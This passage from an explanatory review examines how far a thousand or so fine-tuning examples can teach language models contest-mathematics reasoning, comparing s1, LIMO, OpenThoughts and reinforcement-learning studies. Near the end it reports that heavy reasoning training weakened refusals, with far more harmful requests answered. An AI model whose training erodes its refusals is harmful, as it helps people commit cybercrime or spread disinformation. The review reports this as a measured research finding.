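| 59K-full | 4 fewer to 6 more | −2.6 to +2.2 | −6.6 to +8.6 |

On AIME, the evidence that selection helped is fairly good against the random and diverse sets and borderline against the longest traces. The evidence is much weaker on the other two tests. All the thousand-example models scored between 90% and 93% on MATH500. On GPQA Diamond, the intervals for the differences between s1K and the other sets all include zero, and the 1K-longest model scored 59.6%, two points more than the s1K model.

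The s1 team couldn't detect a difference between fine-tuning on s1K and on 59K-full. This comparison made s1 famous because it seems to show that 58,000 more examples added nothing, but the interval is wide enough to include a gain of six problems from the full set, almost as large as the gain from fine-tuning on s1K in the first place. The intervals also account only for uncertainty about the test questions. The team trained on a single random thousand, and another draw might have done better or worse.

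### How LIMO chose its examples

Ye and colleagues released two versions of LIMO, the first in February 2025 with 817 training examples. Muennighoff and colleagues list its scores as 56.3% on AIME 2024, 94.8% on MATH500 and 66.7% on GPQA, a set of science questions. That put it level with s1 on AIME 2024 and seven points ahead on GPQA. It scored 44.6% on AIME 2025. In July 2025 the team replaced the dataset with a new one of 800 examples and released a better model, which scored 63.3% on AIME 2024, 95.6% on MATH500 and 70.7% on GPQA. The details below come from this second version.

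LIMO started with tens of millions of mathematics problems. Ye and colleagues first discarded every problem that a small Qwen mathematics model could solve in four attempts. Then a stronger model, a version of Qwen that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on 800,000 reasoning traces, made 32 attempts at each remaining problem. They kept only the problems it solved one to three times, which were very hard for the model but still solvable. This left 2,125 problems.

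Three reasoning models, R1 among them, wrote several solutions to each problem. The team read through them, decided what the good ones had in common and turned this into a formula:

- 30% of a solution's score came from its length.
- 20% came from how often it used words such as "check" and "verify".
- 25% came from tentative words such as "perhaps" and "might".
- 25% came from connectives such as "therefore" and "since".

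The team adjusted the word counts for length, kept the best-scoring solution to each problem, and took the top 800. This is a crude measure of reasoning, since word counts don't show whether a check was useful. It favors solutions that look careful, and the team then had to test whether such solutions also make better training data.

### What LIMO found

LIMO used several tests beyond the three in s1. Four were sets of Chinese-language math problems: a 2024 high-school league contest, the 2024 college entrance exam, graduate-school entrance exams, and a new set of elementary-school problems. Another, Minerva, is a set of undergraduate science and math problems.

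| Test | Starting model | LIMO (800 examples) | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 16.5% | 63.3% | 44.6% |
| MATH500 | 79.4% | 95.6% | 85.5% |
| Chinese high-school league | 27.3% | 84.2% | 50.0% |
| Chinese college entrance | 72.1% | 91.1% | 62.1% |
| Chinese graduate entrance | 48.2% | 83.9% | 51.5% |
| Chinese elementary school | 56.7% | 76.2% | 62.8% |
| Minerva | 41.2% | 52.2% | 47.1% |
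| GPQA | 48.0% | 70.7% | 73.3% |

LIMO outperformed its starting model on every benchmark. Its 23-point gain on GPQA is the strongest evidence of transfer, because the training problems were mathematical. The gains on the Chinese benchmarks were also large, but they are weaker evidence because the pool of candidate training problems included Chinese exercises and exam papers from elementary school to university. The smallest gain was 11 points, on Minerva.

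LIMO averaged 78.1% across all ten of Ye and colleagues' tests, about 28 points above the starting model's 49.9%. The team describes the improvement as 45.8 points, but like the 27% for s1, that figure needs careful reading. It is the gap between LIMO and a model the team fine-tuned on 100,000 problems from NuminaMath, a public collection. That training made the model much worse, lowering its average to 32.3%.

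The NuminaMath solutions lack the long exploratory traces that LIMO used, so this comparison changes both the kind and the number of examples. OpenThoughts, a set of 114,000 examples written by R1, is a fairer comparison. The team's model trained on it averaged 58.3% and solved half the AIME problems. Ye and colleagues blame unfocused problem selection. That may be right, but other developers have done better with larger sets than LIMO's. Muennighoff and colleagues list Bespoke-32B, which was trained on 17,000 examples from R1, at 63.3% on AIME 2024, the same as LIMO. So a small set can match a larger one, but these results don't show that small sets are generally better.

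### Better traces, harder questions or more of them

To test whether the word-counting formula picked out anything useful, Ye and colleagues took 500 questions with several correct solutions each, graded the solutions into five levels with the formula, and trained a separate model on each level. Performance on both AIME and MATH500 rose with every level. The questions were identical and all the solutions were correct, so the difference must come from how the solutions were written. But length counts for 30% of the formula, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of checking one's work from the benefit of writing more.

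A companion experiment varied the questions. It used three sets of 500, one of easy MATH problems, one of harder MATH problems and one of past AIME problems, with solutions to all of them written by R1. Choosing harder questions improved AIME accuracy by 16%, and the model trained on AIME problems reached 51.5%. That model also scored 91.2% on MATH500 without having trained on any MATH problems. But harder questions have longer solutions, so length may also account for some of the gain, and training on past AIME problems would be expected to help on AIME.

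*NaturalThoughts* (2025) gives some reason to doubt that picking examples by hand was essential. It reports that 1,000 examples drawn at random from its own collection of a strong teacher's traces did better than LIMO's training set and about as well as s1K. Choosing questions that different models answered differently worked better than choosing at random, and so did favouring long traces. Together with the success of R1's traces in s1.1, this suggests that the source of the traces matters at least as much as the filtering afterwards.

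In the revised paper, Ye and colleagues also varied the number of examples. They ranked all 2,125 problems by the quality of their best solutions and trained on the top 400, 800, 1,200, 1,600 and 2,000.

| Examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (starting model) | 16.5% | 79.4% |
| 400 | 57.5% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 63.3% | 95.6% |
| 1,200 | 64.2% | 95.4% |
| 2,000 | 69.6% | 95.8% |

The first 400 examples account for most of the improvement, and there was little left to gain on MATH500 after that. On AIME, the gain from 800 to 2,000 examples was slightly larger than the gain from 400 to 800. Each doubling of the data added roughly five points, which fits steady but slowing growth with no sign of a ceiling by 2,000. But Ye and colleagues see an early plateau on AIME too, because going from 800 to 1,200 examples added less than a point. The examples added at each step also ranked lower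 in quality, so equally good ones might have helped more. The differences amount to only one or two AIME problems each, so any reading of the curve's shape is tentative.

Judging by the AIME results, a few hundred examples are enough to greatly change how a model reasons, and further examples still help. In LIMA, by contrast, the returns from extra examples seemed to vanish quickly.

### One starting model, three scores

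The s1 and LIMO papers give different AIME 2024 scores for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct before their fine-tuning. Muennighoff and colleagues (s1) reported 26.7%, or eight problems solved, and Ye and colleagues (LIMO) reported 16.5%, or about five. Wu got 13.3%, or four.

Differences in testing probably explain most of the spread. s1 generally used the model's single most likely output, while LIMO averaged results over four outputs per problem, sampled with some randomness. Wu used slightly more randomness and asked the model to solve each problem "efficiently and clearly", which may discourage long reasoning.

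The size of the improvement depends on the baseline. Measured against each team's own baseline, s1 doubled the starting score and LIMO nearly quadrupled it. Measured against the same 26.7% baseline, LIMO improved the score by a factor of 2.4. The final scores were much closer, with s1 solving 17 problems and the revised LIMO averaging 19. The improvement is large with either baseline, but the two projects' multiples aren't comparable.

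### The comparison with LIMA

Both teams saw their results as an extension of LIMA's. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that pretraining exposes a model to a great deal of reasoning, and that fine-tuning on a thousand examples "just activates it". They call this idea similar to the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis. They offer it only as a hypothesis, but *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which returns to the s1 experiments, treats it as established and says the result revealed that the ability was latent in the pretrained model.

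Ye and colleagues write that their work "extends the ideology of LIMA to reasoning tasks". Their LIMO hypothesis is that a small number of well-made demonstrations can bring out sophisticated reasoning in a model that gained thorough knowledge of the subject in pretraining. They propose that the number needed depends on how complete the model's knowledge is and how well the examples show the process of solving a problem, not on how hard the task is.

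LIMA argued that alignment training mostly teaches a model which format to use with people. The LIMO hypothesis adds that a model also needs room to write out long chains of reasoning, and that good examples teach it to use that room. In one sense this is also a matter of format, since the model learns to write a different kind of response. But this format changes which problems the model can solve, whereas a more courteous answer to a factual question contains the same fact.

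If the LIMO hypothesis is right, the small size of LIMA's training set no longer supports the asymmetry claim, though the claim could still be true.

The weak point of the hypothesis is that neither team independently measured what the starting model knew. Ye and colleagues' best evidence is that the same 800 examples helped far less with an older Qwen model, which had seen less high-quality mathematical data in pretraining. Without such a measure, a supporter can attribute any success or failure to how much the model already knew.

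## Was the reasoning ability already in the model?

The LIMO hypothesis rests mainly on Ye and colleagues' comparison of two starting models. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and its predecessor, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the 817 examples of their first dataset. The models have the same architecture and number of parameters, but Qwen2.5 had better pretraining data. After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5 scored 57.1% on AIME 2024 and 94.8% on MATH500, while Qwen1.5 scored 10.0% and 60.4%.

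The examples therefore can't contain everything a model needs to solve these problems. But the comparison doesn't show that Qwen1.5 lacked a latent ability to reason. The two models also differ in the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that followed pretraining, and the newer model's training data may have included the test problems.

### Twenty traces

Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, avoided the first of these problems by starting from the base version of Qwen2.5-32B, before any fine-tuning. They took 50 contest-style problems from an online forum and had QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model, write a solution of about 3,500 tokens to each. They fine-tuned the base model on 10 to 50 of these traces, then compared it with Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, which is more than twice the size and doesn't write long traces,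 on 256 problems from contests held in 2024 and 2025. They counted the fine-tuned model as having switched to reasoning if it clearly beat the larger one, so their definition depends on scores, not on how the model works.

| Data given to Qwen2.5-32B | Examples | Correct on one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ traces | 20 | 17.1% |
| QwQ traces | 50 | 19.3% |
| QwQ traces in the prompt, no training | 20 | 5.4% |
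| Solutions from a model told to think aloud | 2,499 | 12.3% |
| The same, with sample traces in its instructions | 4,953 | 11.5% |
| Human solutions, first version | 50 | 5.5% |
| Human solutions, fourth version | 50 | 4.5% |
| *Comparison: Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct* | – | 11.7% |

Twenty traces are only about 70,000 tokens, too little text to teach much contest mathematics, so most of what the model needed must have come from pretraining. Yet putting the same twenty traces in the prompt didn't work, whereas Lin and colleagues had needed only three examples in a prompt to make base models behave like good assistants. The two experiments used different models and measures, but they suggest that a base model can adopt an assistant's manner from its prompt alone, while long reasoning requires changing the weights, if only slightly.

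The results with human solutions are harder to explain. Du and colleagues asked former contest competitors to write out their thinking on the 50 problems, then had them revise the solutions three times. One revision added headings such as "But wait...". Another put the steps in the order someone would discover them in, because people usually write up a solution after finding it. The model performed far worse than the larger one no matter which version it was trained on. Du and colleagues suspect that the volunteers' styles varied too much for the model to learn a pattern from so few examples.

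Another possibility is that QwQ's text was easy for this student to imitate. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) lists Qwen2.5-32B as the base model of QwQ-32B, the successor to the model that wrote the traces. If a student already assigns fairly high probability to its teacher's text, fine-tuning has less to change. Either way, fine-tuning on careful reasoning by people who are good at mathematics didn't bring the ability out, which casts some doubt on the idea that demonstrations work by showing a model how to think well.

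Fifty QwQ traces with wrong answers worked as well as fifty with correct answers (21.2% against 19.3%), and removing the ten most common reflective phrases made little difference. Harder problems didn't help once Du and colleagues matched the solutions for length, so length may well explain the gain that Ye and colleagues got from harder questions.

The 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 never beat the comparison model after the same training. They started further behind, so they may still have improved, but the result fits the view that twenty traces are enough only for a model that has already learned a great deal.

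### Damaging the traces

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) damaged reasoning traces to find out which parts a model learns from. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 correct traces from QwQ, then repeated the training on altered copies. The table gives averages over MATH500, AIME 2024 and two other sets of contest and olympiad problems.

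| Training traces | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.2% |
| Intact | 66.3% |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| Reflective phrases removed | 63.0% |
| 70% of digits random | 62.0% |
| All digits random | 2.7% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted, final solution kept | 49.5% |
| All steps replaced with steps from other traces | 44.5% |

(Li and colleagues' own table puts the starting model at 56.7%, but its four scores average 54.2%, the figure they use elsewhere.)

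They conclude that the model learns from the structure of a trace and that the content of individual steps hardly matters. The claim about structure is well supported, because shuffling the steps removed nearly all of the gain. The wrong-answer result also fits elicitation, since a model that can already do algebra doesn't need correct algebra in its examples. Most of the small loss in that experiment comes from three AIME problems.

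But the results with random digits show that content does matter. When 70% of the digits are random, the right digit still appears about 37% of the time (the 30% left alone, plus a tenth of the rest), while each wrong digit appears about 7% of the time. The right digit is still the best guess, so the model keeps calculating. When all the digits are random, no digit is a better guess than any other, and the model that learned this could barely solve any problems. A few thousand traces can therefore teach a model something it didn't learn in pretraining, though in this case what it learned was harmful.

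### Bringing reasoning out with less

If reasoning is latent in a model, far fewer than a thousand examples might bring it out. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small base model specialized in mathematics, on a single problem about the force of wind on a sail. The model attempted the problem about a thousand times per training step, and the training reinforced attempts that matched the answer key. Its MATH500 score rose from 36.0% to 74.0%, compared with 75.2% after training on 1,209 problems.

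The sail problem can't have taught the model much mathematics. Before training, the model answered 12.7, which is correct to one decimal place, in 58% of its attempts, while the answer key listed 12.8. *One Sample to Rule Them All*, a 2026 follow-up, reports that training on one well-chosen mathematics problem also improves results in physics, chemistry and biology.

Wang, Yang and colleagues found, though, that a large part of the gain came from learning to format answers rather than from better reasoning, whether they trained on one problem or all 1,209. In one case the untrained model repeated the word "Highlight" and never gave an answer. Training that only encouraged varied output, with no reward for correct answers, raised the score by 27 points. Training on one problem also worked much less well on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which gained five points from the sail problem.

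*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) tested an even smaller intervention, which fixes the first two tokens of a base model's response and leaves its weights unchanged. Olmo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, solved 42% of MATH500 problems by default and 78% when its response began with a full stop, a blank line and the word "Okay". A version trained with reinforcement learning scored 75%. Starting with "Alright," raised Qwen3-14B's score from 72% to 87%. The researchers found no opening that worked for Llama-3.1-8B.

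The opening has less effect on harder problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), Zhang, Lu and colleagues compared a small Qwen3 base model with a version trained by reinforcement learning, on 120 AIME problems. The base model solved 10.0% and the trained one 19.3%. Starting with "Alright" raised the base model's score to 13.2%. Next, wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed, the researchers used the trained model's choice, which changed only about 4% of the tokens and raised the score to 18.4%. Inserting words such as "Wait" by fixed rules didn't have the same effect. So the base model could write nearly all of a good solution, but it needed the trained model's choices at a small number of points.

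Venhoff and colleagues tried to separate the steps of reasoning from the decision about when to take them. They sorted the sentences in reasoning traces into 5 to 15 kinds, such as checking a result or trying another approach. For each kind, they found a direction that makes the base model take that kind of step when added to its internal activations. The base model then wrote the solution, while a reasoning model trained from it determined which direction to add and when.

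This closed about 76% of the gap between the base model and the reasoning model when the reasoning model was trained by reinforcement learning, but only 11% when it was distilled by supervised fine-tuning. Venhoff and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already has, and that distillation also changes the steps themselves.

Since s1 and LIMO are both distilled, this is the best evidence against the view that their examples only brought out an ability the model already had. But the result doesn't apply neatly to them, because the distilled models in the experiment came from DeepSeek, whose 32-billion-parameter Qwen version trained on 800,000 traces. That training may have taught them a good deal that a thousand traces could not. The method also recovered more of the gap in larger models, about 20% at 32 billion parameters. Venhoff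 and colleagues accept that their technique may be worse at capturing what distillation does.

### Is it only that the answers are longer?

A model that writes more does more computation, so fine-tuning might help only by making answers longer. On AIME 2024, Li and colleagues' starting model wrote 825 tokens per problem, while the model fine-tuned on intact traces wrote 15,902. In Du and colleagues' experiments, training on longer traces also gave slightly better results.

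The damaged traces are good evidence that longer responses aren't enough to raise scores. The models trained on traces with shuffled steps wrote even more than the model trained on intact traces, but scored about the same as before training. More than 92% of their responses opened with a word such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", although there was nothing yet to reconsider. The model trained on traces with two-thirds of the steps deleted wrote nine times as much as the starting model and scored no better.

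Wang, Dravid and colleagues reached the same conclusion without training. Their "Okay" opening lengthened Olmo's responses from an average of 4,800 tokens to 6,700, but some other openings produced about twice as many tokens as "Okay" and scored worse than no fixed opening. When the researchers cut all responses off at the same length, "Okay" still did better at cutoffs of 1,000 tokens or more. Hard problems may well require longer responses, but the model also has to use the extra length coherently.

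### Had the models seen the tests?

The other rival explanation is that Qwen models have memorized the benchmarks. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each problem and checked how often they reproduced the rest word for word.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
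| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The mathematics model also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the MATH500 problems after seeing only 60% of the question. These results are hard to explain unless many of the problems were in its training data. The effect disappears on AIME 2025, which came out after Qwen2.5.

Memorization could also explain a surprising result from 2025. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, which carry no information about whether an answer is right, raised its MATH500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this work, the gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, and Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) hypothesizes that such training switches the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

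Wu, Zhang and colleagues tested this with randomly generated arithmetic expressions, which no model could have seen before. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily with correct rewards but not reliably with random ones. The team concludes that the earlier gains came from contamination, meaning test problems in the training data. This conclusion may be premature, because long arithmetic differs from contest mathematics, and random rewards might help only on tasks where a model already tends to use good methods. *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open and lists three possible explanations: contamination, the training algorithm amplifying whatever the model already tends to do, and stronger models gaining more.

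None of these audits covered the 32-billion-parameter model behind s1 and LIMO, though it belongs to the same family. Its MATH500 scores are the most suspect. But memorization can't explain the whole improvement. On AIME 2025, which the model could not have seen, s1.1 solved nearly twice as many problems as the starting model had solved on AIME 2024, which it might have seen. LIMO's gains on the Chinese exams are further evidence, because Ye and colleagues chose recent exams to limit contamination.

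### What "latent" can mean

An ability might be latent in the sense that the model shows it occasionally. With a majority vote, the s1 team couldn't distinguish rare solutions from missing ones. Li and colleagues ran a better check by letting several starting models attempt each problem in OlympiadBench up to 128 times and using an answer checker to pick out a correct attempt if there was one. With between 2 and 16 attempts, the starting models did about as well as versions fine-tuned on 17,000 traces did in one. Llama-3.1-8B gained little from either extra attempts or fine-tuning. In Li and Liu's terms, many of the solutions were accessible before training, and fine-tuning made them more frequent. This is the strongest evidence for elicitation, and it covers the model that s1 and LIMO started from.

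A model might instead be able to carry out the separate steps of reasoning but not reliably use them at the right time. Venhoff and colleagues describe the base models in their reinforcement-learning comparisons this way. In that case, calling the whole ability latent is an exaggeration, because knowing when to check a result is a large part of being good at mathematics.

The word "latent" is least useful when it means only that a little training produces the ability. On that definition, "the examples worked because the ability was latent" just repeats that the examples worked. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) tries to avoid this circularity by using random-reward training as a probe. Since the rewards contain no information about correctness, any improvement has to come from the model and its prompts. The probe can't distinguish a dormant skill from a remembered answer, so it needs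 test problems that the model has never seen.

Much of the reasoning ability that seems latent in a base model may come from earlier training on worked reasoning. "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces in Olmo's mid-training data, a curated mix used late in pretraining. Wang, Dravid and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token version of this mix and repeated that stage of training. Opening a response with "Chicken" then gave 37.2% on MATH500, compared with 2.4% without the replacement. "Okay" had already helped somewhat before mid-training, so the traces weren't the only source of its effect.

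## What does the figure of a thousand leave out?

A thousand is the number of examples in the last stage of training. Most of what the s1 and LIMA models knew came from earlier stages, and other people and models had already done much of the work that made the examples good.

### What else went in

| Input | s1 | LIMA |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 18 trillion tokens, including a good deal of mathematics | Meta's pretraining of LLaMA 65B |
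| Earlier fine-tuning | More than a million samples, then reinforcement learning | None |
| Candidates for the thousand | 59,029 questions | Posts and articles from three large websites, plus a collection of language tasks |
| Judges of the candidates | Two Qwen models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Site users, through their votes, and the researchers |
| Authors of the responses | Gemini Flash Thinking | People, including the researchers |

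These inputs don't matter equally. The earlier fine-tuning seems dispensable, since Du and colleagues got a large gain from twenty traces with a base model that had never been fine-tuned. LIMO's poor results with an older Qwen model suggest that pretraining matters a great deal. The discarded candidates matter somewhat, since a random thousand from s1's pool worked less well on AIME than the selected thousand. *Reasoning Quality Emerges Early* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that LIMA's team chose its examples by hand, whereas later projects have strong models grade and filter long traces, which is very expensive.

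The teacher's effect is easier to isolate, because researchers have had three models answer the same thousand s1K questions. *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models* (Guha, Marten et al., 2026) lists the results. On AIME 2024, the student solved 17 problems after training on Gemini's traces or R1's, but 12 after training on Claude 3.7's. On MATH500, it scored 93.0% with Gemini's traces, 95.4% with R1's and 87.0% with Claude's.

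The thousand traces used to train s1.1 pass on part of what R1 learned from reinforcement learning on millions of samples. The figure of a thousand leaves out that training, and developers had to train the first model of this kind without such a teacher.

LIMA's count is just as incomplete. Stack Exchange users had sorted good answers from bad before the researchers collected any, and the people who wrote the other responses already knew what a helpful answer looks like and when to refuse. The 13 refusals worked on a model already pretrained on a great deal of moral discussion. If s1's thousand examples don't show that mathematics takes little data to teach, because the model's pretraining already included so much of it, then LIMA's don't show this for values either, so the omission alone doesn't show that one is easier to teach than the other.

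The two projects do differ in who can teach the model. Most considerate adults can write a sensible refusal, but the contest veterans in Du and colleagues' experiment couldn't write solutions that a model learned to reason from. This gives the asymmetry claim some support, though only for familiar requests, since people may be poor teachers of how to act in situations that nobody has faced.

### Where a thousand examples fall short

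The best-known comparison is between s1 and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on 800,000 of R1's traces. Muennighoff and colleagues list DeepSeek's model at 72.6% on AIME 2024 and s1 with budget forcing at 56.7%, a gap of nearly five problems. The gaps are much smaller on MATH500 (94.3% against 93.0%) and GPQA Diamond (62.1% against 59.6%). R1 may be a better teacher than Gemini, but that can't fully explain the AIME gap, because s1.1 trained on R1's traces and also scored 56.7%. Muennighoff and colleagues leave open whether a thousand examples could ever match the larger set.

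The real gap may be wider. When Guha and colleagues tested s1 on AIME 2024 with randomly sampled outputs, it averaged 35.0%, compared with the 50.0% its developers measured from its most likely output without budget forcing. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model averaged 55.0% in the same test, though it is less than a quarter the size of s1. It too was trained on 800,000 traces, 800 times as many examples as s1.

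Guha and colleagues did the most thorough study of how the number of examples matters, as part of OpenThoughts, a project that builds public training sets for reasoning. They ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments, nearly all on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. At each step in building a dataset, such as finding questions or choosing a teacher model, they tried many options, fine-tuned a model on 31,600 examples made with each, and kept what worked best.

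The quality of the questions made a large difference even with the number of examples fixed. The model averaged 58.8% on mathematics tests after training on the best source of mathematics questions, but 38.6% after training on one of the worst. For coding, using the best two sources of questions worked better than using sixteen. Removing examples with wrong answers did not clearly help, which supports the s1 team's decision to keep theirs.

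The final dataset, OpenThoughts3, has 1.2 million examples, made from about 75,000 questions that the reasoning model QwQ-32B answered 16 times each. The table shows how the 7-billion-parameter model performed after training on the full dataset or smaller subsets.

| Training examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench (coding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (starting model) | 15.0% | 70.8% | 24.6% | 36.2% |
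| 12,000 | 34.0% | 84.0% | 45.6% | 40.7% |
| 100,000 | 54.3% | 89.0% | 51.0% | 43.7% |
| 1.2 million | 69.0% | 90.0% | 53.7% | 64.5% |

On AIME, each doubling of the data added about seven points between 12,000 and 100,000 examples, and about four points after that. Scores on MATH500 had nearly stopped rising by 100,000. A benchmark of easier problems can therefore make a small set look sufficient when more data would still raise scores on harder problems. LIMO showed the same pattern on a smaller scale.

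Guha and colleagues also fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model on the s1.1 and LIMO training sets and plotted the results as single points beside their own curves. They report that OpenThoughts3 beats existing datasets across sizes. By their measurements, the much smaller 7-billion-parameter model roughly matched s1's 35.0% on AIME when trained on 12,000 examples. That fits earlier evidence that a tiny training set is enough only for a model that has already learned a great deal.

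The limit is clearest in coding. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems checked by running the code, the starting model scored 36.2%. After training on 1,000 examples it scored 22.4%, and after 3,000 it scored 32.6%. It needed between 3,000 and 10,000 examples to recover its starting score, and it reached 55.4% with a million. Most of OpenThoughts3 is mathematics, so a thousand examples in the same proportions would include only about 200 on coding. Formatting may also explain some of the drop. Guha and colleagues' tests mark code wrong if it lacks the expected tags, which they blame for another model's near-zero coding scores. Either way, a thousand reasoning examples didn't bring out coding ability as they did contest mathematics.

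More training on reasoning also weakened the model's refusals. Guha and colleagues gave several models 400 harmful requests, on subjects such as cybercrime and disinformation, and had GPT-4o grade the responses. The share that got the worst possible grade was 14.5% for the starting model and 55.5% for the model trained on OpenThoughts3. Two earlier OpenThoughts models of the same size, trained on smaller sets, fell between them, at 36.8% and 42.8%. None of the OpenThoughts3 data concerned safety, so the researchers hadn't tried to prevent this. Still, developers who teach a skill with a large dataset may then have to restore the values that the training weakened, and the number of examples in the original safety training doesn't include that extra work.

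### Five thousand examples against 89,000

More data usually helps, but a small, carefully selected set can match a much larger one. In *From Weeks to Hours* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 5,000 selected mathematics examples matched OpenThinker-7B, which had trained on 89,000. With 7,500 examples it did 2.5% better.

The usual approach is to have a teacher write full solutions to a huge number of questions and then throw most of them away. The new method, SFTProbe, predicts which solutions will be useful before the teacher has finished writing them:

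1. Candidate teachers each rephrase some sample questions. The researchers choose the teacher whose wording the student finds most probable.
2. The teacher writes only the first 100 tokens of its response to every question. The researchers shift the student's parameters slightly and measure its loss on those tokens. A high loss turns out to be a good sign that a problem is difficult, and they drop the easy ones.
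3. The teacher writes the first 1,000 tokens for the questions that remain. The researchers group together examples whose losses respond similarly to small changes in the student, because such examples would teach it much the same thing.
4. They sample evenly from the groups, and the teacher writes complete solutions only for that sample.

One possible explanation for Du and colleagues' results is that a student learns most easily from a teacher whose text is already familiar to it. The first step supports this explanation. Here too, the teacher was QwQ-32B, which is related to the Qwen student.

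The comparison with 89,000 examples doesn't contradict the OpenThoughts3 results, because OpenThinker-7B is an early model from the same project. It scored 31.3% on AIME 2024 in Guha and colleagues' tests, less than half of the later model's 69.0%. The teachers also differed. R1 wrote the solutions for the early dataset, according to *OpenThoughts* (2025), an earlier version of Guha and colleagues' paper. They later found that training on the same number of examples with QwQ-32B's solutions instead of R1's gave a 2.6-point advantage in mathematics. Part of SFTProbe's success therefore probably comes from its teacher. SFTProbe's 5,000 examples were also drawn from a pool of 192,000 questions, which the smaller figure leaves out.

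Results in other subjects are better evidence for small sets. In medicine, a thousand examples chosen by SFTProbe came within 0.6% of the score from a full set of 23,000, closing 76% of the gap between a random thousand and the full set. That implies that the full set scored only about 2.5 points higher than a random thousand. In physics, the model's average score on olympiad problems rose from 3.58 to 9.14 with 1,000 examples and to 9.76 with 5,000, but the second increase is within the margin of error. It seems that the first thousand examples can provide most of the improvement in some subjects, while scores on the hardest mathematics and coding tests keep rising with larger sets.

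### Learning from practice

All these datasets work by demonstration, in which a model imitates solutions that someone else has written. Developers of reasoning models such as R1 also rely on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model practises. It attempts a problem several times, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. The aim is to maximize

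J(θ) = E_x E_{y∼p_θ(·|x)} [r(x, y)]

Here x is a problem, y is the model's own attempt at it, r is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and E is an average. In supervised fine-tuning y was a fixed text written by the teacher, but in reinforcement learning it changes as the model changes, so training can strengthen a solution that nobody demonstrated. However, if every attempt at a problem fails, every reward is zero and there is no success to reinforce.

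Counting examples is even less informative for reinforcement learning. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, trained models on 2,000 mathematics problems, but each update used 1,024 attempts, 8 at each of 128 problems.

They mainly asked whether this practice gives a model new abilities. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. A trained model always did better than its base model when each had one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook the trained ones. On Minerva, a set of undergraduate science problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In one training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while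 the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

Yue and colleagues read a base model's solutions to 25 of the hardest problems it had solved in a test of grade-school mathematics. For 24 of the problems, at least one solution used valid reasoning, so the model wasn't just guessing. The researchers conclude that current reinforcement learning makes existing abilities more reliable but can also narrow their range.

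Distillation gave a different result. DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter model on R1's traces, and it solved more problems than its base model however many attempts each was given. The s1 and LIMO training sets also consist of other models' traces, so their examples might have added some ability too. But DeepSeek used 800,000 traces, so its result doesn't show that a thousand are enough.

Later work has partly confirmed this. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) also finds that the usual recipe mostly preserves the set of problems a base model can solve, and suggests that it couldn't unlock advanced reasoning in a model as weak as GPT-2. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. Even before the training, about 24% of the model's single attempts at these problems succeeded,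 and it solved all 29 within 64 attempts. Longer training modestly improved reasoning, but learning to format answers brought a much larger improvement.

Other researchers have found new abilities after training by testing on tasks that the base model fails every time. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solved none of a family of programming puzzles in 128 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning in stages, it solved all 100 test puzzles. In *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025), a model that works from images never solved mazes of five or more steps in 512 attempts. Training extended its range from about two steps to six, and it then solved about 10% of the mazes with two turns.

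Puzzles and mazes are narrow tasks, but *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found something similar in mathematics. During training, the model solved some problems that the base model hadn't solved in 256 attempts. A few of these successes might have been luck on a second try, so the paper's other experiment is more convincing. When the researchers trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, the model solved a larger share of difficult problems within 256 attempts than the base model did. Training on problems that the model already solved often could lower that share. On this view, Yue and colleagues measured the harm from practising easy problems for too long, which can hide gains on hard ones.

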